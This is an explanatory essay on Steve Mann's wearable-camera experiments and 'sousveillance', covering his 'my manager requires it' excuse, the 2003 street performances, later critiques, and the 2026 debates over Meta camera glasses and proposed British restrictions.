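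By founding a company, Mann replaced the lie with something closer to a misleading truth. EXISTech exists and Mann is its clerk, but a guard who hears "my company requires it" will assume that somebody else runs the company. The excuse would probably fail if the guard learned that Mann had founded the company and written the rule. The Griefcase does not depend on such an assumption, because an officer can ask Mann to put his thumbs on the latches and see that they stay shut.

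The wearer must also be unable to lift the restriction during the encounter, or the guard can tell him to do so. But he must be able to lift it later, or the authority is no longer one he has chosen. The Griefcase largely meets both conditions, because Mann cannot open it at a customs desk but, as its builder, could presumably take himself off the list at home. The padlock depends more on trust, since his manager might refuse to return the key.

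The insurance policy has the opposite weakness. A customer can leave it for a cent, so it barely binds anyone. A higher price would make the excuse more believable but leave the customer less free to refuse. If going without a camera cost an extra thousand dollars a year, some customers would wear one because they could not afford not to, and the insurer would in effect be making the decision. The same contract could then serve a company that wanted the recordings for itself.

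### The charge of bad faith

Mann took the word "existential" from existentialism, a philosophy in which people have few excuses for what they do. The French existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre used the term "bad faith" for the way people hide their freedom from themselves, for example by acting as though their job dictated what they must do. His best-known example is a café waiter who behaves as if he were nothing but a waiter. A clerk who says "I have no choice" may also be acting in bad faith.

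Mann states the existentialist premise that individuals are entirely free and thus entirely responsible. He then observes that clerks escape responsibility more easily because they are not free, or can claim not to be. His technology is meant to give individuals the same advantage, and he admits the irony of empowering people by relieving them of responsibility for their actions. An existentialist could object that the technology does not relieve them of responsibility, since Mann chose the manager, the padlock and the casino, and so remained responsible for whatever the glasses recorded as a result.

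The objection needs only the link between freedom and responsibility that Mann has already stated, so it would not help him much to answer that he belongs to no existentialist school. He describes existentialism as a label for several different revolts against traditional philosophy and says he deliberately avoids making it too clear whose work he is building on.

A better defence is that bad faith involves deceiving oneself, and Mann knows what he is doing. He designed the excuse, explained it in a journal and signed the explanation as a mailroom clerk. He imitates the clerk's evasion so that the clerk will notice it, an aim he states in the heading of his summary, "Humans being clerks can make clerks be human". This defence fits a performer who later takes credit for the performance, but it fits ordinary users less well. Someone who bought a camera and an insurance policy to avoid awkward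 questions might come to believe the excuse. If many people did so, clerks would also learn a standard reply, and user and clerk could each insist that someone else was responsible.

Even when the performance succeeds, it does not always affect the clerk as Mann wants. A clerk who decides alone whether to allow the camera has stepped out of the role and taken responsibility. But in the reaction Mann reports most clearly, the clerk runs to find a manager. The customer can then question someone with more authority, while the clerk has again left the decision to a superior.

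## Public trials, criticism and the camera glasses of 2026

In 2001, Mann and his students tried the manager's excuse on the public and compared reactions with and without it. *Sousveillance* (Mann, Nolan and Wellman, 2003) describes five performances in the streets, shops, restaurants and malls of a large English-speaking Canadian city. Hundreds of people took part in or watched each one. Mann wrote the paper with Jason Nolan, who worked at a media design institute, and the sociologist Barry Wellman. The title means watching from below, as when a customer photographs a shopkeeper, and reverses "surveillance", which is French for watching from above.

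### Five performances in Canadian streets and shops

The method came from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who studied unspoken social rules by breaking them. Many large stores did not want customers to take pictures, but the authors had never seen a sign that said so.

They expected ordinary people to let other ordinary people film them, as long as those being filmed could see the camera and the pictures. They expected staff in places with surveillance cameras to object, and to mind the challenge to their authority more than the pictures. They thought staff would often relent if the wearer seemed to represent a large company. The paper does not say whether they settled on these expectations before the performances.

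| Performance | What the wearer did | Reported reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Projected live video of passers-by onto the ground, with a company's web address | People took it for advertising and rarely objected |
| 2 | Used a hidden infrared camera for the same projection | People looked for the camera, and objections increased in malls |
| 3 | Added an obvious camera, worn on the head | Staff objected, but less if the wearer seemed unable to stop it |
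| 4 | Showed staff earlier hidden-camera recordings of their own shops | Staff often ignored the recording if there was a plausible reason for it |
| 5 | Wore dark camera domes as fashion, with a glossy brochure | Reactions varied with the size of the dome |

The third performance matters most for Mann's argument. The camera flashed and clicked every 19 seconds, so nobody could miss it, and staff reacted badly. When the wearer put on a headset and told a remote "boss" that people seemed to be objecting, the bad reaction disappeared. The authors arranged the wearer's possible answers on a scale:

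- **Will not:** the wearer refuses to stop, and the confrontation escalates.
- **May not:** a contract requires the wearer to take pictures, and the situation stays neutral.
- **Cannot:** the camera has no controls, or screws hold it to the wearer's head, and staff usually accept it.

This is the best evidence that a wearer can gain power over a situation by giving up control of the device, or by seeming to. The headset comparison is also more informative than the *Leonardo* article, because the camera was equally obvious with and without the excuse. But the authors do not say how many employees faced each version, or whether the shops were similar. Mann designed the performances, carried them out with his students and helped write up the results. A wearer who claims to be following orders may also sound friendlier than one who refuses to stop, and that alone could calm a guard.

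The paper is inconsistent about how well the excuse worked. In its account of the third performance, most security staff dropped their objections once the wearer seemed to lack control, but according to its conclusion, acceptance came only in the fourth. One performer, Jennifer Marchand, found the experience exhilarating but recalled that guards rushed over, told the group it was for their own good and then laughed at them.

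The authors also reported more objections in casinos, jewellery stores and other places with many surveillance cameras. Those businesses have more to lose from theft, which could explain both the cameras and the objections.

In the fourth performance, the wearer and the employee could each say that a policy required them to photograph the other. The authors thought the two could then chat about the weather, sports and working conditions, which is friendlier than a quarrel. But Mann had hoped in *Leonardo* that the clerk would stop hiding behind a superior, and here both people do so. The authors compared the wearer's excuse to the "Eichmann defense", a Nazi official's claim that he had only followed orders.

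### When other people took control

Saying "I cannot take it off" works only on people unwilling to use force. In February 2002, security staff at the airport in St. John's, Newfoundland, stopped Mann before a flight home to Toronto. He said they strip-searched him and tore electrodes from his skin, and that without his equipment he became so disoriented that he boarded the plane in a wheelchair. The search took place five months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the wires attached to his body gave the staff an obvious reason to look more closely.

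The second dispute took place at a McDonald's on the Champs-Élysées in Paris on 1 July 2012. Mann said that one man tried to pull the EyeTap glasses off his head, that another tore up a letter from his doctor, and that they pushed him into the street. McDonald's replied that its staff remembered a polite exchange with no physical altercation and denied damaging his belongings. Mann published pictures from the glasses. He said the computer normally overwrites such images, but the damage had left them in its memory. If so, the men preserved the pictures of themselves by causing the damage, much as an aggressor was supposed to trigger HeartCam. The pictures could help identify who was there, but still images are weak evidence of who pushed whom.

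In both cases, Mann lost control of the device to people he had not chosen. Unlike the casino visit, this was "theft of control" in his sense. The doctor's letter gave him the kind of real outside authority his scheme relies on, but by his account it did not protect him.

Mann had already concluded that organisations were the main problem. In *Sousveillance* (Mann, 2004), a personal narrative with the same title as the earlier study, he wrote that hostility from individuals had declined sharply from the mid-1980s and largely disappeared by the 1990s, while hostility from organisations had grown. His example was the Art Gallery of Ontario, where he said guards pushed him out without first asking him to leave. The chief curator later gave possible copyright infringement as the reason.

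### The people in the picture

Very few people wore cameras when Mann made that observation. By November 2026, individuals were objecting again. Hansard's *Violence against Women and Girls* (2026) records a parliamentary debate in which the Liberal Democrat MP Anna Sabine described women who woke after a night out to find that videos of them had gone viral. Men wearing smart glasses had filmed them without their knowledge. Sabine had also met a teacher who campaigns against the glasses, and he pointed out that a girl who notices such a camera has to approach the man herself and ask him to stop.

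Mann's criteria do not protect a woman who is filmed secretly, because under his six attributes anyone in front of the camera is merely part of the surroundings. A man could secretly film women with glasses that are perfectly observable to him and controllable by him.

The word "sousveillance" does not settle the matter either, because Mann's 2004 paper used it both for watching people in authority and for any recording a participant makes of his or her own experience. A man filming a woman he doesn't know in a bar may fit the second meaning, but she is not in authority over him. The political case for filming a guard, who already has cameras and some power over the customer, does not extend to filming her.

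Mann and his co-authors considered people who had not agreed to appear. They argued that the second performance was less intrusive because passers-by could choose whether to take part. The projector also showed people their own images immediately. A small light on a pair of glasses is much easier to miss, and a woman who later finds the video online can no longer choose whether to appear in it.

### Trust and bargaining power

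Mann's other reply is that people will get used to it. He made this argument with Mir Adnan Ali in a defence of sousveillance that the legal philosopher John Danaher examined in 2014, in two essays published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Their case is mainly economic, and Danaher reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. People avoid some useful deals because the other side might cheat.
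2. A recording of what each side promised makes cheating easier to prove, and so riskier.
3. People who record their dealings can therefore make more of these deals.

Danaher doubted that recording would always help. Two chief executives negotiating a merger might each insist that the other switch off the camera as a sign of good faith. Ali and Mann expected few deals to fail for this reason, because people would stop finding the cameras offensive as more people wore them. Danaher admitted that he no longer notices the cameras on trains, but he thought the argument was circular. Ali and Mann expected wearable cameras to become common because they would be economically useful. But the cameras won't be useful if too many people refuse to deal with someone who is recording, and people will get used to them only if they become common. A railway company doesn't face this problem, because it can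 install cameras without asking each passenger.

The British debate gives some support to Danaher's doubt. Sabine told MPs that sales were soaring, yet opposition was becoming more organised. However, speeches and campaigns do not measure public opinion, and people may still get used to the glasses given more time.

Danaher's stronger objection concerns unequal bargaining power. Ali and Mann suggested that careful customers could use their recordings to prove to an insurer that they were low risks. Danaher replied in the second essay for IEET that the insurer could then demand recordings from everyone. The law often requires people to buy insurance, so they could not just refuse. Customers would adjust their behaviour to suit the company, and recording by individuals would become coercive surveillance. Employers could similarly make constant recording a condition of every contract. EXISTech's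 life-insurance customers were free of this pressure only because they lost so little by going without a camera.

Ali and Mann also argued that a personal record helps people challenge a bureaucracy that has decided their case on poor information. Danaher thought this would depend on whether the decision had a rational basis and whether the person could find out what it was. Internal rules may be too complex or vague to help, or may give officials wide discretion. A recording can prove what a clerk said, but it does not oblige the clerk's superiors to explain their decision.

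### Whether watching from below weakens those above

The 2003 study's opening example of sousveillance is the video that Los Angeles resident George Holliday took of police officers beating the motorist Rodney King in 1991. Mann and colleagues noted that the video led to a trial but not to convictions. That was true of the 1992 state trial, but a federal jury convicted two of the officers the following year. The case shows that a bystander's video can help bring police to trial, but the verdict still depends on courts the bystander does not control.

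The authors were also unsure about a world in which everyone records, and accepted that it might "only serve the ends of the existing dominant power structure" by making monitoring and data collection normal everywhere. The novelist William Gibson was more hopeful in the film *Cyberman*, suggesting that surveillance would be neutralised if everyone watched the watchers.

Gibson's suggestion depends on both sides being able to make similar use of what they record. A post on The Society Pages, a sociology site, pointed out that well-funded institutions build surveillance systems for their specific needs, while people watching from below usually adapt technology made for something else. An institution can also search its recordings and act on them, but a customer may be able to do little more than post a video.

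Mann later coined "McVeillance" for the practice of filming people while forbidding them to film back, and defined it more precisely as the ratio of surveillance cameras to sousveillance cameras. A restaurant with eight cameras on the ceiling and two customers carrying cameras has a McVeillance of 8/2 = 4. If six more customers arrive wearing camera glasses, the ratio falls to 1. But if all six pairs of glasses send their recordings to one company, that company gains six viewpoints inside the restaurant. The ratio doesn't account for who controls the cameras, which had been Mann's main question in the 1990s.

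In a 2016 paper for a workshop at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, Mann added "metaveillance", or seeing sight itself. He had developed ways to make a camera's field of view visible, for instance by moving lights through a room that glowed where the camera could see them. This extends observability from the wearer's own device to other people's cameras. It would help someone in the street learn that a camera is pointing at them, but it wouldn't show them what happens to the picture afterwards.

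### Who controls a pair of camera glasses

Like the devices Mann was trying to build in the 1990s, Meta's camera glasses put a camera, microphones and a computer into ordinary-looking frames. Their wearers own them and normally decide when to take a picture, so the glasses pass the simplest test of control.

The glasses do less well on observability as Mann defined it in his thesis, which requires a device to inform its user of what it is doing. The wearer knows that the glasses have taken a picture but cannot see what Meta does with the data. Sabine told MPs that Meta's terms allow it to train its AI on content from the glasses, and that the company relies on the wearer's consent even for strangers in the picture. Women's Agenda's *Smart glasses put women and girls at risk. Australia won't ban them* cites a 2025 policy update under which photos and videos stay on the wearer's phone, while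 Meta keeps voice recordings in the cloud for up to a year by default. Both descriptions can be correct if Meta trains only on material that leaves the phone, for example when a wearer asks the AI about a photo. Wearers would then need to know which actions send a picture to the company.

People may also see the recordings. In April 2026, the Singaporean MP Joan Pereira asked, without naming a manufacturer, about concerns that overseas contractors might review content from some AI glasses. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied that existing data protection law covers these products. The law may give people a remedy, but it does not let wearers see who is viewing their recordings.

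Control has a similar limit. A wearer can take the glasses off, but this is a poor substitute for an override, as it was with Mann's advertising filter. Stopping the camera also doesn't let the wearer decide what happens to recordings the company already holds. Mann gave up control of his images too when he let strangers copy them from the Web in the 1990s, but he did so deliberately. Accepting long terms in order to use a new pair of glasses is a much less deliberate choice. Under the thesis definition, it is "theft of control" if the wearer wants more control than the company allows.

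The Raven Prism 1 glasses run on Linux, which Mann chose for WearComp because people could inspect it. This addresses one of his concerns, but a device can run Linux without giving its owner control. Android phones also use the Linux kernel, and many manufacturers lock them so that owners cannot replace the software. To meet Mann's standard, the Prism would have to let its owner install modified software, and the code that runs its camera would also have to be open. Any service that processes the pictures off the glasses would raise the same questions as Meta's.

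Giving owners more freedom could also make things worse for everyone else. Sabine described "ghost Meta" shops that offer to remove the recording light. Their customers are changing their own hardware to suit themselves, a freedom Mann complained that employers denied their workers. If software controls the light, open code would make it even easier to switch off.

### The proposed British restrictions

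The British government has begun to consider rules to protect people from being filmed with smart glasses. The safeguarding minister, Satvir Kaur, told MPs in November 2026 that the government was "looking into options to restrict smart glasses in certain settings" and to restrict sales to certain users, according to Self (2026) in *Lib Dems*. Kaur did not say which users or settings. Josh MacAlister, another minister, promised clearer guidance for schools a week after the debate, according to Tes' *Smart glasses shouldn’t be ‘anywhere near’ schools, says minister* (2026). Australia has already banned the glasses in places such as pools, gyms and government buildings, according to TechRadar's *Putting the 'ban' in Meta Ray-Ban*. Sabine objected to that approach because it suggests women are safe only in certain places.

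Parliament has acted faster on its own premises. From 7 December 2026, it is banning camera glasses and similar wearables from the Westminster estate, according to The News International's *Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses face ban across UK Parliament estate* (2026). Phones and current smartwatches are exempt, so visitors will still have cameras with them. The rule mainly affects devices that can record unnoticed, like those Mann used to film shop staff.

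The ban allows exceptions for medical care and disability. The Liberal Democrats would go further and restrict sales of camera glasses to people with a certificate of vision impairment or an assessment from a National Health Service low-vision professional. These rules in effect apply the "cannot" end of the 2003 scale, since they favour people who need the device over those who merely want it. The wearer again has to cite an outside authority, but this time the state chooses the authority and can check the claim. Sabine said that the Royal National Institute of Blind People saw great benefits in the technology but did not want to become a "fig leaf" for Meta.

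In 2003, Mann and colleagues called the regulation of surveillance cameras "as much pacifier as solution", because outsiders would still control the recordings. The same objection would apply to a restriction on sales alone, because it would not change how Meta uses existing footage. The Liberal Democrats partly address this by also proposing to end the data protection exemptions that, they say, let companies train AI on the footage.

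Their proposal for tamper-proof recording lights and shutter sounds conflicts more directly with Mann's principles, because it would stop owners from altering part of their own device. The conflict would be smaller if the manufacturer wired the light into the camera's power supply and left the device's software open. Neither the owner nor the company could then easily run the camera in secret, and a second light inside the frame would show the wearer when the camera was on. The owner would lose only the ability to film people without their knowledge, but Mann relied on that ability in ShootingBack.
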